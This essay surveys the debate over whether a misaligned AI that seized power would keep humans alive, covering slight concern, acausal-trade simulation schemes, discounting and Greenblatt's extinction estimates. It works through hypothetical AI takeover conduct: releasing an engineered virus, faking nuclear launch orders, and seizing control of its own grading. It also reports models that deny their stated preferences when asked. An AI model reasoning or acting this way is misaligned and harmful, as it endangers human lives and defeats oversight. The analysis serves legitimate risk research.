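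So an AI would have enough resources to help all of these claimants, but it would still need a reason to care about any of them. People who replied to the GPT-100 comment argued that humans stand out because they created AI. One also defended the comparison with parks, since Earth's share of the planets' total mass, about 0.2 percent, is probably no larger than the share of Earth's land that humans have set aside. But humans created parks because some of them valued wild places, so parks are evidence of what a little concern can do, and not of how an AI with no concern would act.

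Motives other than concern also become more effective when sparing humans takes so little. One reader asked whether a superintelligence would see more than a 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance that it was in a simulation testing whether it would spare its creators. If it did, and had as much to gain by passing the test as by keeping all the sun's energy, it might let sunlight reach Earth out of self-interest. Others compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The AI would also have to consider testers who wanted the opposite, and it might find the question too uncertain to act on.

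### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book discusses why an AI wouldn't leave us alone in such a big universe and the hope that humans would remain useful as trading partners. *Resources for Chapter 5* also argues more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Even an AI that wanted something humans can provide, such as conversation or scientific data, could probably get more of it by using the same matter and energy in some other way. People would have a future only if the AI wanted there to be flourishing people in particular.

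*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, says that the book's title does not express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might save him. But it says an AI is still overwhelmingly more likely to use up Earth for some purpose of its own and kill everyone in the process.

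Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, traces the book's basic story, including the claim that keeping humans alive won't be the most efficient way for an AI to get what it wants, mostly to writing from 2005 to 2008. A Lawfare review calls the central thesis unproven because the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These doubts are about whether an AI that cares nothing for humans would ever be in charge, and they give no reason to think such an AI would spare anyone.

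### When size does matter

Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about humans would need the Solar System to be large, since far more sunlight falls on Earth than human bodies use. He is right that the size doesn't matter if the AI cares a lot, because it would keep people alive even if it had only one planet, or if it doesn't care at all, because it would not spare them however much it had.

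Whether an AI between these extremes would spare humans does depend on how much energy it has. Suppose an AI would give up at most a billionth of its energy for humans. If it had only the sunlight that falls on Earth, it would let them die, because their bodies alone would need 5,000 times the energy it was willing to give. The same AI with the whole output of the Sun could leave Earth fully lit and use less than half of what it was willing to give.

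Yudkowsky complains that people switch between two bad arguments. When he tells them that the Solar System's size won't protect us, they say that AIs will love us like parents, and when he disputes that, they say that the Solar System is large. He has a point about anyone who relies on either claim alone. Christiano and Shulman rely on both, and because Earth is such a small part of the Solar System, their argument requires far less than parental love. One commenter criticised Yudkowsky for writing 3,000 words without addressing their argument. Another replied that there is a time for basic arguments and a time for advanced ones.

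The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the combined argument. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference. They would still call it a tragedy for humanity to get so little, but their main objection is that the AI's other preferences would probably distort its preference for free people, so that it would want to edit the humans it kept.

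## What slight concern is, and whether AIs would have it

Whether an AI would want to edit the people it kept depends on what it cares about. In the argument for sparing humans, slight concern means the AI would give up a small share of its resources to keep people alive. But writers also use the phrase for attitudes that would let everyone die. To see the difference, imagine an AI with no rivals that could keep people alive by delaying its expansion for a month. The delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion of what it could reach.

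### Four attitudes towards humans

In an online exchange with Soares, Christiano defined "kindness" as caring about whatever weak agents actually exist and helping them get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on this. Soares thought the word had too many other associations, so he called it "pseudokindness". An AI that would spend a trillionth of its resources this way is "pico-pseudokind", after the metric prefix for a trillionth. An AI that would spend a billionth could accept nearly 60 times the delay in the example, but a pico-pseudokind AI could wait only about two days, so it might scan people's brains and let their bodies die. Christiano accepts that this matters at a trillionth, but thinks that no one would have to die at a billionth.

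A preference that only breaks ties is much weaker. One commenter guessed that most AIs, given two otherwise identical worlds, would choose the one with humans in it, because humans feature so heavily in the data AIs learn from. But the AI in the example chooses between a world with people and a world without people that has an extra quarter of a galaxy, so it would take the extra stars. The same commenter estimated that, near the physical limits of computing, the matter that keeps one person comfortable could do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers could in 3 billion years.

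An AI might instead follow a rule against harming those already present. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the debate, suggested that in the simplest case such an AI would treat people and their surroundings as a sealed system, set aside some computing power for it and let it run. He thinks "preference" is a poor word for this, because an agent that pursues preferences looks for ways to intervene. Here the AI should leave people alone, or offer them options without manipulating them. An AI with a strict rule would wait a month or a thousand years if the rule required it, because the rule doesn't limit how much the AI must give up. But the rule would have to cover side effects, or the AI could still kill people with the heat from its factories. Nesov also notes that a sealed civilisation can destroy itself, as ours might by building AI.

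An AI could also care about something that only resembles humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that people are safe only if the AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy the puppets it could make from their bodies. Stronger concern of this kind would not protect existing humans. An AI that planned to fill a tenth of the universe with its own improved humans would have no reason to wait a month to spare the existing ones, because it could make the improved ones later.

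In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a partly aligned AI would not hold all our values at a low weight and give us a proportionate share of the universe. It might lack some of our values entirely. They give the example of an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might repeat the same best day for ever, though they do not expect this to happen.

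### From caring a little to spending a little

An AI that really cares about existing people may still spend nothing on them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend all your money on peaches rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples.

Suppose that an AI values each galaxy at 1 and the survival of humanity at *w*, and that its values simply add up. It will wait a month only if *w* is greater than 0.25. An AI that valued humanity as much as a tenth of a galaxy, with its billions of stars, would therefore let everyone die. Now suppose that the AI has diminishing returns, so that it values each doubling of its resources *R* equally. Its total value is then

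ln *R* + *w*.

If this AI loses a small share *c* of its resources, ln *R* falls by about *c*, however large *R* is. The AI would wait a month if *w* were greater than 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and finding more galaxies would not change this threshold.

Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns. He defines slight caring as a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He would call the weaker attitude a slight preference. He thinks slight caring is fairly natural because humans have it. Even people with quite utilitarian views, he argues, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive. The commenter thought Greenblatt's description fit people and parliaments, but not the typical AI that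 learns by being rewarded for results.

The commenter also argued that an AI's quick answers could overstate how likely it is to preserve Earth. If a model chooses partly at random, it will sometimes pick a preserved Earth over another galaxy, even though it prefers the galaxy. But preserving Earth takes many steps, and the model could abandon the plan at each one. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of continuing at each of five steps, it would finish only once in 10 billion attempts.

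Greenblatt's definition makes the argument for sparing humans valid, but it also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because an AI must still prefer that people live after it finds out how much else it could have.

### Why an AI might have it

Christiano took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 percent confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth of kindness. He found this surprising because humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, have far more. People care a little about what actual cows want, as well as liking the look of cows in a field. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. A millionth of the world's yearly output is about $100 million, roughly the budget of one large animal charity.

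Humans also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. One commenter objected that people put far more effort into acting against animals' wishes than into serving them, so a tiny amount of kindness guarantees nothing if other motives outweigh it. Christiano had already acknowledged that people kill cows because they want something from them. He claims only that people would not kill cows for arbitrarily small gains.

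Wild animals may be a better comparison, because people mostly harm them by taking over their land, much as an AI's industry would harm us. People have wiped out many species this way. But saving a species often meant giving up farmland or timber that people depended on, which was much more than a billionth of what they had.

Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which would give kindness many chances to appear. Suppose that an AI has *n* equally strong preferences and that each has a 1/*n* chance of being kind. If these chances are independent and *n* is large, the probability that at least one preference is kind is

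1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 63 percent.

With a million preferences, a single kind one would control a millionth of the AI's resources. But if the preferences were all kind or all unkind together, the chance that any were kind would be only one in a million. Nobody knows how independent an AI's preferences would be, or how likely each one is to be kind. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from everything it encounters. They think this tendency may be a human quirk from peer pressure and our tribal past.

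Humans are only one example, and we might be judging AIs by kindness only because we happen to have it. Christiano thinks this objection would work if we had predicted that AIs would like art because humans do. But any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether it was going to kill them, even if the species itself wasn't kind, so the question doesn't depend on a trait that humans happen to have.

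Yudkowsky argues that human kindness depended on many accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being nice and AIs almost none. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes humans look less unusual, because other minds will have causes of their own and the differences will tend to average out. If kindness had ten independent causes of similar size, it would vary only about a third as much, relative to its average, as it would with one.

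This averaging works only if the causes are independent. If all ten came from living in small groups of relatives, an AI could lack them all. But Christiano can name causes that apply to AIs in particular. Developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and people expect AIs to at least appear kind. Being kind to humans is also a very good way to succeed during training.

Yudkowsky expects such training to produce a trait that only correlates with kindness, just as evolution selected people for eating nourishing food and having children, but they went on to invent ice cream and condoms. Christiano finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky accepts that similar and seemingly weaker pressures made humans kind, and that humans stayed kind in conditions very different from those they evolved in.

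Christiano was impressed by one opposing argument, that continued training could remove kindness from AIs. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, and might have removed their kindness if it had continued at the same pace after they became clever. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as they become more capable. Christiano thinks continued training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, but agrees that an AI would eventually lose it if trained long enough on tasks where it was a serious liability. Overall, he thinks the arguments that AIs would not be kind could lower the probability of kindness to 50 percent or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

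### Kindness that goes wrong

Soares grants that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thinks there are many ways to care about weak agents, and that most of them would not preserve us. An AI might grant every wish that fitted within its budget, so that only the most careful people survived. It might act on what people say they want, on what their behaviour suggests they want, or on what they would want if they were wiser. It is also unclear whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up.

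He doubts that humans have the kind of concern that Christiano describes. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thinks people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise want to improve it. Even if sparing humans took few resources, that would not protect them if the AI could think of a slightly better use for those resources.

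Christiano answered that most people would stop helping in a particular way if they found that the recipients hated it, though a few unusual utilitarians might carry on. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure the humans will transform their society in some way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first is more likely to be right, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually let them make their own decisions, and don't need a theory of what they would want if they were perfectly wise.

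Soares feared that people would agree to every step of the help and end up somewhere they would never have chosen, like teenagers who gain the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. This worried him more than help that people would hate from the start. Another participant asked why a helper with the same worry wouldn't leave the weaker species alone.

By the end of the exchange, Soares was slightly more inclined to think that an unaligned AI picked at random would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument justified giving this at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, and was unsure where he would end up. He had also said he was not sure he would be more than 90 percent confident that this kind of caring would fail to keep people alive.

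Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might hold people to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Or it might put digitised brains in a simulated world and leave them alone, until someone learned to control the simulation and became a permanent dictator. They present these as illustrations and expect that a real AI would not start down this path at all.

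These examples support their claim that few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future, but they don't all end in extinction. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive. Someone else in the exchange pointed out that the human preference not to die out is so simple and widespread that almost any attempt to measure what people want should detect it. Far more kinds of caring would let people survive than would let them flourish.

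### Whether it would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, raised a different problem. An AI about as capable as a human might share our idea of kindness, but he expects that idea to stop making sense as the AI gains power and understands the world better. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped because they came to think that no such beings existed, not because they became more cruel. Habryka thinks that concepts such as "agent", "weak" and "preference" could turn out to be similarly confused.

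He suspects that after enough thought he himself would give people alive in 2022 no special weight over others who could exist instead. An AI that still cared about something human-like might care about an exaggerated version of it. For a language model, this could be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text, though he stresses that this is speculation.

Christiano pointed out that this is a prediction about humans as well as AIs. He did not believe people would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to think about it. Greenblatt thought Habryka's view implied that humans, on reflection, would choose to end the human race and use the resources for something else, and he found this implausible. He could imagine wanting to end spare copies of himself, but not the lives of people who wanted to go on living. He also expected many humans or aliens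 to make binding promises before they finished reflecting, so preferences that would not survive reflection could still have a large effect.

The comparison with gods is imperfect because people stopped serving the gods when they decided the gods did not exist, whereas an AI that revised its concepts would still find 8 billion people who did not want to die. The AI would also have to decide early what to do with Earth, since its industry could ruin the climate soon after a takeover. A promise made then could protect people even if the AI later lost interest in them. But a superintelligence might reflect so much in a few days that it lost interest before making the promise.

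Another participant thought the outcome would depend on whether the AI cared about people the way we care about friends or the way we care about a culture. People who love their country would often change much of it if they had unlimited power, and people who love dogs might redesign them to be prettier or more obedient, but few would take a friend apart to build a better one. He expected AIs to lack this restraint, because human ideas about friendship developed over a long time among people who could push back when mistreated.

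### What today's models show

Researchers can test some of these claims in a limited way by asking existing models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of the world and told them to choose the one they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The main experiments used 500 descriptions, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, because the wording and order can affect the answer.

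They then gave each outcome an average value and a variance, fitted to the model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, whose choices were also more consistent. For the largest, the chance of preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first was below 1 percent. When the questions were open-ended, the largest models named the outcome with their highest estimated value more than 60 percent of the time.

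To compare lives and other goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value of *N* units of a good *X* to the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the good. If two goods have the same *a*, a difference in *b* gives a fixed exchange rate between them. An exchange rate of ten to one, for instance, means that the two values of *b* differ by *a* ln 10, or about 2.3*a*.

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

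These results are worrying in some ways, but they do not suggest that GPT-4o was indifferent to humans. An AI that valued an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one could still care about Americans far more than sparing them would require. The logarithmic curves often fitted very well, which suggests diminishing returns, as in the case where an AI's willingness to wait does not depend on how many galaxies it can reach. But the study did not measure what share of its resources a model would give up to save humanity, or show that the curves would hold at the scale of galaxies.

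The study also found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. An AI like this would have a reason to protect the values it cared about most, but slight concern is by definition a weak preference, so the AI might not mind losing it much. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because they learned from overlapping data. If this continues, competing AIs may well all start with some concern for humans or all start without it.

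A model can also act kindly without caring about people. Suppose training left a model wanting only high grades. It would be kind as long as its grader rewarded kindness, but if it took control of its own grading, it would no longer have that reason to be kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that an AI that is nice 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. It could behave well for many reasons, and most of them might stop applying once it was powerful enough to reshape the world. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could change a model's preferences. Training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias in new situations too. Further training could therefore strengthen or weaken a model's concern for people. One commenter doubted that language models have preferences in the relevant sense at all, however kind they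 seem.

Current models are still some evidence for slight concern. As another commenter observed, people at MIRI and on LessWrong once expected developers to build advanced AI mainly by rewarding it for results, which they thought would leave it with almost no niceness. Models that learn from human writing start with a range of human attitudes, including kind ones. This makes slight concern more likely than it would be in a mind with no human influence, but it is little evidence about which attitudes would remain in a superintelligence that had taken power against its makers' wishes.

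### Payment instead of concern

An AI with no concern for humans might still keep them alive if someone else made it worthwhile. Both Christiano and Greenblatt consider this kind of trade more important than concern itself. Greenblatt expects AIs to have a motive to spare humans. When asked, he said about 60 percent of that expectation came from trade and 40 percent from intrinsic niceness, though he was not confident in the split.

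The simplest buyers would be aliens. Soares accepts that an AI might scan people's brains and store the scans in case it later met a friendly civilisation that wanted them. The aliens could trade something the AI valued for the scans and then give the people somewhere to live. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions this possibility too. But the AI would have to scan everyone first, and their bodies would probably die. If no buyer ever appeared, the scans might never be run.

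Distant civilisations might also influence an AI without making contact, if each side predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade. Matolcsi (2024) proposes a way to do it in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humans build an aligned superintelligence, they should use some of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI. When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the humans would watch how it treats the people there. If it leaves them free and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the humans would reward it with ten planets in the real universe.

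An AI that takes over our world would then have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. By sparing people, it would give up one planet if it was real and gain ten if it was simulated, so an AI that cared only about the number of planets would spare them if it saw more than a 1 in 11 chance of being simulated. Matolcsi requires the AI to change its code to make itself safe for humans before it is clever enough to find out whether it is simulated, so the change would already be made if it later learned that it was real.

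The price is higher if sparing people also delays the AI's expansion. Let *q* be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed in aligning AI, and let *S* be the share of resources that each of these spends on rewards. Assume that every AI values resources in simple proportion to their amount, and that successful civilisations and unaligned AIs can reach about equally much. If sparing humans means losing a share *c*, it is worthwhile for the AI when

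*qS* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

It makes no difference whether the successful civilisations run many simulations with small rewards or fewer with large ones. Matolcsi thinks enough people would be willing to contribute for *S* to reach one ten-millionth. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its resources, even if it had to compete with expanding aliens, so *q* would have to be above 9 percent. If the delay were a month and there were no aliens, a *q* of about 1 in 6,000 would be enough, based on Ord's figures.

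Soares thinks *q* could be far smaller. Giving humanity a 20 percent chance of success expresses uncertainty, and doesn't imply that 20 percent of possible futures go well. The outcome might already be almost settled. If success required 75 quantum events to go our way, each with even odds, *q* would be about 3 × 10⁻²³, and the survivors could offer all their resources and still struggle to secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi replies that we should also count civilisations that resembled ours 200 years ago and then took a different path. The AI would only need to believe that some of them succeeded and thought of similar proposals.

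They also disagree about who would run the simulations. Soares sees no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans, since they could equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a civilisation like ours would have an especially good reason to simulate this moment in history. Soares had argued that an AI could tell the real world from a simulation by today's humans, perhaps by watching how the stock market responded to its trades. This argument is much less convincing against simulations by a civilisation that controls many galaxies.

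Matolcsi does not think the plan would work on every AI. Some might refuse to take the simulation idea seriously, and some might want things so terrible that no decent civilisation would reward them. An AI that needed to kill people to win power would probably still do so, because the reward would be small compared with the chance of controlling a universe. He expects the plan to work best on an AI that wants only to survive or to protect its reward signal, since it could get nearly everything it wanted with very few resources. Such an AI might even hand power to a successor aligned with humans, in return for a guarantee that it could go on existing.

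## When slight concern is enough under one dominant AI

An AI might want to keep people alive because it cares about them or because it hopes to be paid, but that motive has to outweigh everything the AI would gain by letting them die. In a comment on Hutchinson's post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that "any tiny motivation is enough", because today's civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources.

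To see when he is right, let *k* again be the share of its resources that an AI would give up for people, and *c* the share it would lose by sparing them. Let *b* be whatever else it would gain from their deaths, such as the removal of an enemy, measured as a share of everything it hopes to have. The AI spares people if

*k* > *c* + *b*.

An AI in full control has nobody left to fight, so *b* is usually close to zero. In the discussion of his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guessed that keeping Earth itself intact would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. By Ord's figures, a three-year delay loses 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies. That is less than a billionth, so an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would leave Earth intact.

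### An impatient AI

The same concern is far too weak if the AI is even slightly impatient. Imagine one that values anything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay pushes back everything it will ever gain, so by its own reckoning it loses a twelfth of 1 percent of the total:

*c* ≈ 0.01 / 12 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴.

Suppose a dominant AI would give up a billionth of the future's value to spare humans, and sparing them would delay its plans by a month. If it discounts the future by 1 percent per year, the delay loses about 0.08 percent of that value. This is more than 800,000 times what the AI would give up for humans, so they die. It would accept the delay only if it discounted the future by no more than about 1 percent per million years.

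Greenblatt's own threshold, in his notes for Redwood Research, is looser. He counts an AI as too impatient if it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay, a discount of about 0.1 percent per century. An AI with that discount would need a thousand times as much concern for humans as the one in the example.

He also points out that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted might have lost its value by the time they won, and because humans could more easily offer them a deal they would accept. But this helps only with very impatient AIs. If a takeover took five years, the value of winning would fall by 97 percent for an AI that discounted the future by half each year, but by only 5 percent for one that discounted it by 1 percent a year. The second AI would have nearly as much reason to seize power as a perfectly patient one,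 yet after winning it would not wait even a month for humans' sake.

Companies commonly discount future profits by several percent a year. Nobody knows whether training would lead an AI to discount its whole future at a similar rate, but if it did, slight concern for humans would fall far short of what is needed to spare them.

### Priorities too small to act on

A patient AI might still never get round to acting on its slight concern, just as people often neglect tiny priorities. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely, because training selects strongly for competence and should remove most obvious kinds of irrationality. But the AI would have to act on this concern before its factories ruined the climate, while it could put off most of its other minor interests until it had a galaxy's worth of resources.

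It might also have too many minor interests. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes suggested that an AI could care about a huge number of other things at least as much as it cared about humans. If it had *n* equally strong preferences and gave each an equal share, humans would get 1/*n*. That share would be enough for a month's delay only if *n* were below about 60 billion, so the objection would fail even for an AI with a billion such preferences.

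Another commenter worried more about an AI with only one preference left. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that AIs, once they could reason about their own goals, would keep only their strongest motive, perhaps to make their goals more stable. Such an AI would have no concern for humans, however kind it had been before.

### Other plans for Earth or its people

When sparing people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference can decide whether they live or die. Christiano writes in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that even very weak preferences either way would matter more than the resources the AI could gain by killing them.

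A critic of Greenblatt's argument asked why we should count only the slight preferences that help us. An AI might also slightly prefer to make Earth's economy as large as possible, restore its ecosystems or turn it into a place where everyone obeys the law, and any of these could involve getting rid of the people. Greenblatt answers that an AI can do almost anything it likes with Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else. If it wanted a planet-sized data centre, for example, it could move everyone into shelters first. So *b* stays small unless the AI's plans concern the people themselves.

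Because humans feature so heavily in training, an AI might end up wanting people to be different in some way that they would consider as bad as death. Greenblatt thinks that an AI that reflected on such a preference would probably replace it with one less tied to the particular people alive. But the same reasoning could also lead the AI to drop the preference that is supposed to save them, which is also about those particular people. His best reply is that respect for the wishes of whoever already exists is a general principle that covers living humans without singling them out. A wish to remake 8 billion specific people is harder to derive from a general principle.

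Outsiders could also give an AI a reason to harm people, just as they could offer it something in return for sparing them. Greenblatt finds it hard to see why anyone would want a powerless population dead, except to carry out a threat against someone who cared about that population. He expects such a threat to lead to something worse than death.

An AI that cared about too many creatures might also be a problem. One commenter argued that if it valued whales and chimpanzees as much as humans, it would have to rescue animals that depend on one another in complicated ways, which would be much harder than building shelters for people. But it could avoid taking the ecosystems apart by leaving Earth alone, and if Greenblatt's guess of three years at most is right, an AI willing to give up a billionth could still do that.

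### Before control is secure

All of this applies to an AI that has already won, but *b* can be enormous while an AI is still fighting for power. Suppose that an AI has a 90 percent chance of a successful takeover, and that releasing a deadly virus would kill most of humanity and raise this chance to 91 percent. Releasing the virus would gain it, on average, 1 percent of everything it hopes to control. That is 10 million times as much as an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources would sacrifice to save people. Even an AI willing to give up a thousandth would release the virus.

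*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares humans under AI to an imaginary civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want to let the octopuses go extinct if saving them was completely safe and took almost no resources, and the paper suggests that AIs trained on human writing might feel much the same about us. But an AI that has not yet secured its power cannot assume that leaving us alive is safe.

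People disagree about how much a dominant AI would gain by killing humans. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought that an AI killing people to gain an advantage was by far the most likely route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only a little cleverer than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to do without human workers, it could make its plans much simpler and safer by killing people with an engineered virus.

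Greenblatt replied that coups tend to be surprisingly bloodless, often because bloodshed would make them less likely to succeed. An AI could build power gradually, and an early massacre would only add uncertainty and provoke a stronger response. He gave the example of AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast of a takeover in which the AIs kill people at the end. Greenblatt thinks the killing made almost no difference to their chances of success. An AI might also spare people to keep its human allies during a transition. Even if it did kill people, it might not need to kill as many as possible, since killing 90 percent might not help it much more than killing 30 percent.

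Several people objected that coup leaders limit the violence because they want a population to rule, which an AI would not need. Greenblatt pointed out that countries that live off minerals need few of their citizens, and their coups are not massacres either. Someone answered that such regimes still have to sell their minerals to foreigners, who might impose sanctions. So the history of coups is weak evidence about an AI that needs neither subjects nor customers, and better evidence about one that still depends on people to run power stations and chip factories. By this reasoning, killing people would help an AI most after it had enough robots to manage without us but before it became too strong for us to threaten.

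A very fast AI might pass through that period in days. The commenter who expected extinction thought people would probably survive a takeover only if a single AI pulled ahead so quickly that it could leave them alive without effort. He noted that Greenblatt and others hopeful about survival consider such a sudden leap especially unlikely.

Another commenter feared that an AI might take over by starting a nuclear war, perhaps by faking launch orders. Such a risky plan would be more attractive if the AI thought a rival might strike first. Greenblatt estimated that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, and the commenter accepted that his own information on nuclear winter was probably out of date. Greenblatt agrees that the number of AIs matters. With many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass death, and even failed takeover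 attempts could kill a great many people.

Killing during a takeover is therefore the most important exception when comparing one AI with many. A dominant AI usually has to defeat humans, and perhaps other AIs, to become dominant, and slight concern does almost nothing to restrain it until then. Comparing a secure dominant AI with a group of competing AIs partly means comparing the winner of a contest with AIs that are still in one. If the winner killed most people while taking over, its later generosity can help only the survivors.

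### Greenblatt's estimates

In September 2025, Greenblatt tried to put numbers on all this for a case in which misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from concern or from trade. He also sees about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough to protect people from industrial expansion, because the AIs were impatient, neglected it or were caught in an industrial race. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

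0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70 percent. But he gives a 30 percent chance to a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. He therefore lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the result to 72 percent. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly at all, which makes survival slightly more likely again.

He estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The 15 percent matches the chance, on his figures, that the AIs have no motive to keep anyone alive. The table also gives his estimates for the other two causes of death.

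| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The total chance of extinction is therefore

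15% + 4% + 0.85 × 5% ≈ 23%,

which Redwood Research gives as about 25 percent. By extinction, Greenblatt means that a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks that about 35 percent of people would die. He does not show how he gets this number, but his other estimates imply something close to it. He expects industrial expansion to kill about 14 percent of people on average without causing extinction, and the takeover itself about 20 percent. If these are independent, and AIs that want people dead add a few percent more, about 36 percent of people would die in the cases where humanity survives. The expected share of people who die is then

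0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half.

These figures are judgements, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort. His estimates have also changed. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then said he was closer to a third, and later changed the figure to 20 percent in an edit. After the debate about his 2025 notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to perhaps 35 percent. He doesn't think people should act very differently whether the expected death toll is 25 percent or 90 percent, since a takeover would be a disaster in either case. In 2023, Christiano separately guessed that a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

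Greenblatt's result depends heavily on trade. In the discussion on the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that AIs would give up more than one ten-billionth of their resources out of concern alone at about 35 percent. For trade, he gave about 75 percent, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody else paid them more to do something different. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

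1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

almost exactly his original 85 percent. But he agreed that they are related, because both become less likely if kindness is rare among powerful minds. They also depend on conditions that may not hold. The true figure by his own later estimates should therefore be somewhat lower than 85 percent. And if trade did nothing, there would be a 65 percent chance that the AIs lacked enough concern to wait six months, so most takeovers could end in extinction even with a single AI in charge.

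### Why others expect a different outcome

A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He gave about 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to trade with humans elsewhere who had aligned AI, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens. If we replace Greenblatt's 85 percent with this reader's estimate and change nothing else, industrial expansion alone causes extinction in almost 90 percent of takeovers.

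He gave training only 1 percent because he thought many things would have to go right for an AI to care about people in a way that still protected them once it was superintelligent, and that if developers could manage that, there would be no takeover. This is a good argument against strong concern, since an AI that cared a lot about people would be less likely to seize power from them. The argument is much weaker against slight concern, because an AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for people has almost as much reason to take over as one that would give up nothing.

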